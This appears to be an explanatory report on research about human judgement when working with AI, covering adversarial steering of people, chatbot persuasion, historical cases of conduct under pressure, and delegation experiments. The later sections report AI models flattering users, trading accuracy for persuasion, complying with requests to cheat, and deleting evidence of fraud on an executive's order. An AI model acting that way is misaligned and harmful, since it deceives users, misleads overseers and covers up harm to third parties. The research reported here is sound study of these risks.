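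People's answers to imagined dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what they do. Dries Bostyn and two colleagues told participants that a machine was about to give a painful electric shock to a cage of five mice, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a cage with one mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Of those facing real cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined the choice. Answers to standard trolley problems didn't predict what people did when facing the real cages. In an experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people could keep money by letting someone else receive painful shocks, and they kept far more of it when the money and shocks were real than when they were imaginary. So a system that learned human values from imagined cases could end up with values stricter or laxer than the ones people act on.

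### An adversary that learns to steer people

Dai predicted that people have adversarial examples of their own, which a search could find. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran such a search on simple choices. In their main game, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares on a screen and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each turn, an adversary decides which squares, if any, will pay. It tries to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

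1. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate human players, using the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary. From a player's past choices and rewards, the network estimates how likely she is to pick each square next.
2. They trained a second network, the adversary, by trial and error against the imitation, because training it on live people would have taken far too long. The adversary scored whenever the imitation picked the target.
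3. They ran the adversary on 157 new people. The imitation now made no choices of its own. It followed each person's play and gave the adversary a running summary of what she had learned so far.

These people picked the target 70% of the time, instead of the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary did this mainly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the player was about to pick the target, so she never saw them. Suppose that over 100 turns she picks the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. If 22 of the target's rewards fall on turns when she picks it, she is rewarded on 31% of those turns. If only 3 of the other square's rewards fall on turns when she picks that one, she is rewarded on 10% of them, so it is sensible for her to prefer the target, even though the evidence she sees is misleading.

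The attack depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, without human data, reached only 58% when the researchers tested it on the model that imitated people.

In a second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. An adversary that controlled only the timing of the rare shapes raised the average number of errors in 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7, without any information about the person's responses. In the third task, an investment game, the person sent the adversary money, which was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to send back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments once people trusted it. Another, trained to make the final earnings equal, produced a fairer result than random repayments did, so the same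 method can also work in people's favour.

The players had only cents at stake and little reason to think hard, and none of the tasks involved a moral question. On the other hand, the researchers had data from only a few hundred people. A company with records of millions of users could build a much better imitation.

### Altered images and human vision

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, that the small changes that fool image classifiers also slightly affect people, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. They showed people two nearly identical copies of a picture, altered to push classifiers in different directions, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The changes were between 2 and 16 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. Even with unlimited time, people picked the copy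 the classifiers favoured a few percentage points more often than chance. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke, but classifiers react to the same changes far more strongly.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced a much larger effect by allowing bigger changes and designing them with classifiers trained to resist attack. At the largest size they focused on, the changes typically altered each colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of that size rarely affect what people see, and changes designed with an ordinary classifier also had little effect. But when the changes were designed with the attack-resistant classifiers, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original picture. The researchers could also choose a different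 animal in advance and get people to name it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among the nine options. Letting people look for 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference.

It is debatable whether these people were wrong. If a search adds enough fur and whiskers to a picture of a frog, someone who calls it a cat is partly right. There is also evidence against the broader idea that the same images fool people and classifiers. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people who seem to agree with a classifier about an adversarial image are often making educated guesses from the image's colours and the short list of possible answers, and the agreement drops nearly to chance with better controls.

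People used to be clearly better than neural networks at recognising images that were merely distorted. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on twelve kinds of distortion, and people did better on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others, even when both kinds were types of visual noise.

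That lead has mostly gone. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that were unlikely to be in models' training data, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. It tested 19 people in a laboratory and dozens of models. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and easily beat that person on the other three. People still outperformed every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which broke the picture into bent vertical lines.

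Models and people still make different mistakes, though. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analysed people's answers under 65 levels of distortion and found that people did no better than guessing in 11 of them. Where people could still recognize something, their errors were generally more like other people's than like any model's. This makes a person a useful check on a model but a weaker check on another person.

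In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two attack-resistant classifiers strongly disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, but the two rates had to average 50% because each person's choice always matched exactly one classifier. A fairer test used 17 classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

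People also remain much harder than neural networks to fool with tiny changes to an image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. This may be partly because an attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do this for a brain, so attackers have to design attacks on people using an imitation of the brain. Better imitations could shrink the human advantage even if people don't change.

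### Persuasion by chatbots

In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The version they had optimized hardest for persuasion moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those initially opposed. When the researchers contacted some participants a month after ordinary persuasive conversations, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

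The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, but the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Opinions about politicians moved less, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was several times the effect earlier researchers had measured for campaign advertisements, but few people changed their vote. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Participants in all these studies had agreed to the conversation and were paid for it, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

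Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory dropped by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later, which is unusual for an experiment of this kind.

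The method can also promote false beliefs. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. With its safety restrictions removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When told to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A second, corrective conversation undid the new beliefs.

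### Flattery and quarrels

An AI can also distort people's judgement without arguing for anything, by telling them they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often models do this. They collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the forum had decided that they were. On average, 11 leading models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

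Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

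The researchers did not include a neutral version for comparison because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. The researchers measured the effects straight after one conversation and mostly asked about intentions. They did not check whether participants later made up with the other person, or whether a year of such conversations would have a larger effect or none.

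Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. These replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, yet participants frequently described the chatbot as fair or objective. This resembles the value corruption the salesman experienced. Few people, on reflection, would want an adviser that makes them worse at apologizing, but a company that trains its model on users' ratings is likely to build one.

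### Learning an AI's bias

People can adopt an AI's errors even when it doesn't flatter them or try to persuade them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on these responses answered "sad" 65% of the time.

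The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If someone's labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a network scores highest by answering "sad" every time, which makes it right in 53% of cases. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it did this. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, its bias stayed at 3%.

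A new group of people then did the face task alongside the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" about 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" 61% of the time. People who saw another person's answers showed no such drift. The drift was smaller when the researchers presented the network as a person, so believing that the answers came from a machine contributed to the effect.

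In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from an algorithm that was accurate, biased or erratic. The accurate one made people's own estimates more accurate, and the biased one made them more biased to a similar degree. But people believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People asked whether an AI has affected their judgement may therefore fail to notice the influence of a biased one.

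A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. When asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six people, participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The shifts in all these experiments are modest, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long they last. But the experiments show that a person checking an AI's work can gradually become less independent of it, which makes her agreement weaker evidence that the AI is right.

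### When reflection and warnings help

Several of these experiments suggest that explicit reasoning is as fragile as quick judgement, which Shah had doubted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some of their philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects. The most persuasive chatbots changed people's minds by giving them claims to reason about.

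People can also argue fluently for a view they don't hold. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues asked 160 people in Sweden to fill in a questionnaire about moral issues, then used a trick clipboard to reverse the meaning of two statements. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

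Telling people that a message comes from an AI doesn't protect them much from its influence either. Participants in one of the experiments on imagined quarrels trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as strongly. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found the same for political messages with an AI label. Such a label gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show which part of the message to doubt.

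More specific help has worked better. Bence Bago and two colleagues asked people to judge news headlines in a hurry while remembering a pattern, and then again with time to think. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short YouTube advertisements explaining common manipulation tricks, which made viewers about 5% better at recognizing those tricks within the next day. The conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs also worked by giving people reasons to reconsider.

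Reflection seems to help when a person can check a claim against something independent, as someone judging a headline can check it against what she already knows about the world. The player choosing between two squares could have thought for an hour and still preferred the target, because the adversary controlled everything she knew about the game. Shah is right about the first kind of case and Dai about the second. Which kind better describes a person working with an AI depends on how much of her information comes from the AI and whether she has the time and means to look elsewhere.

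## How people have behaved in disasters, atrocities and nuclear alarms

In experiments, people usually risk a few dollars or an unpleasant afternoon. Historical records show what people did when lives were at stake, but they weren't randomly assigned to their situations, and many witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts.

### Looting and mutual help

Decades of research suggest that looting is rare during the emergency itself, at least in industrialized Western countries, according to *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994). Crime usually falls below its everyday level, and most people help each other. Officials and journalists often expect ordinary people to steal, and rumours of looting are common. After tornadoes struck Arkansas in 1952, 58% of the people interviewed in the damaged areas had heard such stories, but only 9% had lost anything they thought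 a looter might have taken, as the review *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* (2024) reports. A fall in recorded crime is weak evidence by itself, because police have more urgent work after a disaster than recording thefts, but surveys of residents don't show a wave of unrecorded crime.

There are exceptions, such as the widespread looting on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo wrecked more than 90% of the island's homes and infrastructure in 1989. Researchers blame ineffective officials, corrupt police, and the high crime and sharp class divisions that existed before the storm. If they are right, people in a disaster largely carry on with the habits and loyalties they already had, good or bad.

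*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* gives examples of these habits persisting. In a crowd crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men, and in a fire at a Kentucky supper club, the elderly and infirm got the most help. But the solidarity usually fades after a few weeks, according to *Social movements and collective behavior*, and Quarantelli notes that false damage claims and dishonest repair contractors tend to appear during the recovery.

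In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used security camera footage rather than witnesses' memories to study 219 public quarrels and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, for example by holding an aggressor back. The rate was similar in all three cities, even though people feel much less safe in Cape Town. Many of these acts took little courage, because some clips showed only heated arguments and a calming gesture counted as help.

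On average, about 16 bystanders were present and about 4 of them intervened. Victims got help partly because so many people were around, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would act by about 10%. A crowd can therefore help a victim even when most of its members do nothing. A hybrid system with a single overseer has nobody else to step in if that person does not act.

### Shipwrecks

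The sinkings of the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* look almost like an experiment on time pressure. Both ships were large British liners with similar passengers, and both captains ordered that women and children leave first.

| | *Titanic* (1912) | *Lusitania* (1915) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Iceberg | German torpedo |
| Time to sink | 2 hours 40 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Survivors | 712 of 2,208 (32%) | 768 of 1,958 (39%) |
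| Who survived | 70% of women and children, 20% of men | Women and men at similar rates |

Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, concluded that time made the difference, because the instinct to save oneself acts at once while social norms need time to take hold. Torgler told Science News that this was the crucial finding.

The ships differed in other ways too. The *Lusitania* tipped so far to one side that half of its lifeboats swung out of reach and the other half were hard to launch, as Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* explains. Getting a place in a lifeboat may therefore have depended on agility, however politely people behaved. The researchers had data on thousands of passengers, but the time available varied only between the two ships, so they had just two observations of how time affected behavior.

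*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. Women had a clear survival advantage in only two, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, a British troopship that sank quickly off South Africa in 1852. In 11 of the others, women were clearly less likely to survive than men. Excluding the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, about 18% of women survived, compared with 35% of men. Women did no worse relative to men when the ship sank quickly. Crew members were 19 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, although their duty was to get the passengers off.

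Elinder and Erixson sum up their findings as "every man for himself", which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Men may have survived more often partly because they are stronger on average and can move faster through a tilting corridor, and sailors because they know the way out. The figures show that men rarely gave up their places, but can't show how many people pushed others aside or stopped to help someone who then drowned.

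The captain's order may matter more than time. In the fullest version of the analysis, women's survival relative to men's was about 10 points better when the captain had ordered women and children first. That result rests on only three ships besides the two famous ones, and a simpler version found almost no effect. The crew also has to carry out the order. On the *Titanic*, officers reportedly fired at men who disobeyed. On the *Arctic*, which sank in 1854, the captain gave the same order, but crewmen seized lifeboats and no women or children survived.

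### Reserve Police Battalion 101

On 13 July 1942, a battalion of about 500 German policemen entered Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, with orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot all the other Jews. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. Most were middle-aged dockers, drivers, salesmen and clerks from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. Only about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, and all were old enough to have grown up with other moral standards.

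Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the order with tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men then came forward. During the day others avoided killing by asking a sergeant for different work, loitering near the trucks or deliberately missing. In his later book *Ordinary Men*, Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped. The rest continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

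Fear of punishment doesn't explain this. One lieutenant had refused the evening before, and Trapp protected him until he went home to Hamburg, where he was promoted. Other men who refused got extra guard duty and insults. Some of those who shot admitted that they hadn't wanted their comrades to think they were cowards. Two who refused explained that they had businesses at home and didn't need a career in the police.

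The killing soon became easier for those who had kept shooting. Over the next year and a half the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. One man said years passed before he began to consider that he had done wrong. If he had held ordinary moral views before the war, as Browning thinks likely for many of the men, this was value corruption, and it took much less than the salesman's two years.

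The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations but argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed Jews because they thought it was right. He also argued that a murderous form of antisemitism had been common in Germany long before Hitler. He pointed to acts that peer pressure doesn't require, such as humiliating victims and posing for photographs. One captain brought his new wife to watch the clearing of a ghetto. Goldhagen gave little weight to the policemen's claims of reluctance because they were suspects in a murder investigation.

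Browning replied that Goldhagen's method guarantees his conclusion because it discards every sign of reluctance. He also pointed out that men from other countries, with no German upbringing, took part in the same killings. But Browning's evidence on antisemitism is thin, because the interrogators hardly asked about it and the men they questioned didn't bring it up. Many historians now give ideology more weight than Browning first did, without accepting Goldhagen's picture of a whole nation ready to kill.

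Goldhagen's account implies that the men's values stayed the same and the war let them act on those values, while Browning's implies that conformity and ambition overrode or changed them. On either account, the men's decades of ordinary life in Hamburg would have given their neighbours very little warning.

### People who rescued Jews

Other people risked their lives to hide Jews. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognized more than 28,000 of them. The true number must be higher because many rescues left no witnesses, but rescuers were still a tiny fraction of the population of occupied Europe.

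In the 1980s the sociologist Samuel Oliner and the education researcher Pearl Oliner compared interviews with 406 rescuers and 126 people who had lived in the same countries without rescuing anyone. The rescuers more often said their parents had taught them that moral duties extend to everybody. That teaching may have been one reason they helped, but hiding a family for two years may also change how someone remembers her childhood.

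Chance also played a large part. About two-thirds of the rescuers first helped because somebody asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the interviews and found that nearly everyone who was asked agreed. That rate is inflated, because the sample contained three times as many rescuers as other people, and fugitives presumably approached those they trusted. Still, a direct request seems to have led many decent but passive people to help. Social networks helped too. Robert Braun found that Jews in the Netherlands were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a church whose members were a religious minority in their area. Such congregations were close-knit and could keep a secret.

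### The submarine B-59

In nuclear alarms, far fewer people make the decision. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba with one nuclear torpedo each. American ships and aircraft cornered one, B-59, on 27 October. The US Navy was dropping small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, and the US government had sent Moscow a description of the procedure. The Soviet captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that collects declassified documents. The captain of B-59, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach his headquarters and didn't know whether war had begun.

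Accounts of what happened next conflict. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, describes hours of underwater explosions, with men fainting in temperatures above 45°C. In his account, Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

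Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced, in a version published in a later National Security Archive collection (2022). In his account, American aircraft dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired their guns close by. Thinking he was under attack, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

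Ketov wasn't aboard the submarine, but Arkhipov was. In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov didn't mention a nuclear order or his part in preventing one. He said only that it became clear within a couple of minutes that the aircraft were firing past the boat, and that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and assumed he was at war. Popular retellings often describe a vote among three officers, with Arkhipov casting the only vote against, but Orlov describes a consultation.

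The rules for using the torpedo are also uncertain. In one version, which Drent (2003) reports in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* from interviews with the submariners, only the defence minister could authorize its use. Ketov remembered an admiral telling the captains that they could also use it if an attack made a hole in the hull. Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Ketov as recalling that the admiral also advised them to fire their nuclear torpedoes first and worry about the next step later. Nobody reports a hole in B-59. Drent warns that the submariners were recalling events from forty years earlier and that some of their stories are far-fetched.

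### Stanislav Petrov

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov could not launch anything himself. He had to report to his superiors, who would advise the country's leaders, and the leaders would have had only minutes to respond.

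Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing, but it couldn't have detected missiles until they came over the horizon. He later admitted he was never completely sure. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

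Judging whether a warning was credible seems to have been part of Petrov's job, although retellings often say that he disobeyed orders and saved the world. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had called the warning genuine. They might have waited for the radar. His report was still impressive because it removed a step towards war at a dangerous moment, but the available evidence doesn't show how many steps remained.

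### Alarms that nobody lived to describe

Historians can study Petrov and B-59 because neither alarm ended in nuclear war. Suppose there have been ten such alarms, each with a 10% chance of starting a war. The chance of getting through all ten would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so avoiding war would be unsurprising. Even if each alarm had a 25% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding one would be about 6%. People looking back from a world without a nuclear war will always count ten good outcomes, whatever the risk was.

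The number of alarms is also unknown. The B-59 torpedo incident stayed secret until 1995, and a lone officer who resists a false warning makes a much better story than a technician who finds a faulty part, or an officer who would have passed the warning on but was off duty. Petrov and Arkhipov show that people can stay calm in such a position, but we can't estimate from two famous cases how often people would.

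### Rulers without constraints

Researchers can compare many rulers who had few limits on their power. Christian Davenport, a political scientist, studied data on 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that governments generally repress their people less where leaders face political competition and wide participation. This doesn't prove that power corrupts, since ruthless people may be more likely to become dictators.

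Leopold II of Belgium helps to separate these explanations because he ruled two countries under different constraints. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) uses him as an example. In Belgium, where he needed the support of parliament, his reign brought wider voting rights and laws protecting workers. In the Congo Free State, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villagers to collect rubber, and historians think that millions died. He had the same character in both places, but the constraints were not the only difference. Many Europeans at the time regarded Africans as inferior and would have tolerated crimes in the Congo that they would not have accepted at home.

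The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Economic growth often changed after the death of an autocrat, for better or worse, but not after the death of a democratic leader. When leaders are unconstrained, a country's fortunes depend much more on who happens to be in charge. Growth is a narrow measure, however, because a ruler can be good for the economy while murdering his opponents.

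Even dictators have needed other people's support. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would have less to fear from insiders, so the behavior of past dictators may understate what a person would do with unchecked power.

### Conditions that helped people act well

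Extra time helps if it brings new information. A minute's delay on the conning tower let Savitsky learn that the aircraft weren't attacking, and the quiet radar screens gradually confirmed Petrov's guess. At Józefów the policemen had all day, but they already knew everything that mattered. A few found ways to avoid the killing during that time, but most got drunk and grew used to it.

Permission to refuse had surprisingly little effect there. A man who refused faced little official penalty, but he left the killing to his comrades and looked weak in front of them. The first man to step forward probably made it easier for the others, as the refusing "teachers" seem to have done in Milgram's laboratory. Trapp probably made it easier too when he silenced the captain, though some of the ten or twelve may have just needed longer to decide. Trapp still passed on the order and spent the day in the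 village complaining about it. Browning thinks it matters more that the offer made no difference to the outcome than that it was so unusual.

Some people who resisted had a source of confidence outside the hierarchy. The men who refused to shoot at Józefów mentioned their businesses, and Petrov credited his civilian education, saying his colleagues were career soldiers trained to obey. These are the men's own explanations, and many policemen with good jobs at home presumably did shoot. But they are a reason to ask what an overseer would lose by refusing.

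Social norms worked best when everyone could see what they required, as when a neighbour lay under rubble. Most people rarely experience a disaster, but the right thing to do in one is usually obvious and has been known since ancient times. The right thing to do was also clear at Józefów, but there the norm of loyalty to comrades worked against doing it. Neither group had to work out what was good in a situation that no existing norm covered, unlike the player who finds sentient creatures in a computer game.

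The nuclear alarms were closer to such a situation, since no officer had ever seen a real nuclear attack. Petrov could still test the warning against his understanding of how a sane enemy would start a war. A person supervising AI agents in an unprecedented crisis may have no such knowledge, and the agents may be her only source of information about it.

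## Experiments on how people behave when an AI acts for them

An order usually passes through other people before it takes effect, as it did through Arkhipov on B-59. *Delegation* to an AI means having it act for a person who gives it instructions, goals or examples. This can remove the intermediaries, and it may also change what the person is willing to ask for.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested both effects in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a version of the die-roll task used to study honesty. Every participant saw the same ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

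In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four methods in the table. In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The two studies had almost the same results, so the table gives approximate rates for both.

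| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

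Random assignment makes the groups comparable. So if 95 people in 100 are honest when they report results themselves, and only 15 in 100 are honest when they set a machine's dial, then at least 80 in 100 would report honestly themselves but set the machine to be somewhat dishonest. A person who is honest alone can therefore be part of a dishonest human-AI hybrid.

The 15% is close to the roughly 14% that random choice would produce, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But people clearly weren't choosing at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated chose maximum profit. The result also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial. Still, anyone who moved the dial even one step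 away from accuracy counted as a cheat, and some people may have assumed that any setting the experimenters offered was allowed.

### Why vague instructions might make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who reports a six after rolling a one can hardly miss that she is lying. If she instead tells a machine to maximize profit, it determines which false rolls to report, and she never has to state a lie herself. Similarly, a ride-sharing company's algorithm, designed to maximize profit, prompted drivers to move to create an artificial shortage and raise fares.

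This explanation fits the order of the results, but not all the details. The lie is explicit in a rule such as "if I roll a one, report a six", yet people who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps it is easier to decide to lie once, in advance, than on every roll. The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when the method let them be vague, but the method made no difference. Answers to their questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern either. The experiments are strong evidence that the way people instruct a machine affects how much dishonesty they ask for, but much weaker evidence of why.

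Other people may not accept delegating to an AI as an excuse. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judged a stingy offer less acceptable when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it.

### Agents who can refuse

The results were less alarming when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they mostly do with today's AI agents. In a third study, 390 people wrote one set of instructions for a human agent and one for a machine. They judged that about a quarter of their own instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same rate as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%. Instructions to machines were no more dishonest than instructions to people.

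Human agents were less likely than AI agents to follow instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In a further test on 55 such requests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The gap remained when people received instructions meant for machines and machines received instructions meant for people, so wording doesn't explain it.

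Suppose 100 people delegate the task and 14 of them ask for maximum cheating, which is about the rate in the study. Human agents would carry out about 6 of those requests and GPT-4 about 13. Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 would roughly double the number of fully dishonest reports, even though the requests are the same.

A fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. This time people did ask machines to be slightly more dishonest, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. When the instructions were to declare nothing, GPT-4 obeyed 61% of the time and human agents 26%. But Köbis and colleagues report that both declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases. The gap arose because 39% of the human agents softened the order without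 openly refusing it, by declaring part of the income, which GPT-4 rarely did.

The human agents may have resisted more than employees would, because they lost only a few cents by refusing and had no boss telling them to go on, unlike the participants in Milgram's laboratory, whom the experimenter told to continue.

### Warnings to the machine

The researchers also tried adding a warning to the models' instructions. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, the second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's message.

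In the die-roll task, any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still mostly cheated on request unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. This is impractical as a safeguard, because a user who wants to cheat won't add a prohibition, and a company would have to write a separate one for every kind of task.

### Current models

All four of these models are old. More recent tests use different tasks, so they can't show how often a current model would cheat on a die roll, but they show that models differ greatly.

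In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at a fictional company and told them to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The chief executive then asked them to delete messages from an employee who had discovered fraud. The messages made it fairly clear that the employee had been attacked for it. Twelve models deleted the evidence in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four, although it had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice. Models may refuse an obvious crime but go along with petty dishonesty. The study used a single invented scenario, and some models may have recognized it as a test.

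Research misconduct is a relatively petty form of wrongdoing. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models can identify a breach of research ethics when asked, but don't always refuse to help with it. They refused more often when told to consider the norms of research before responding.

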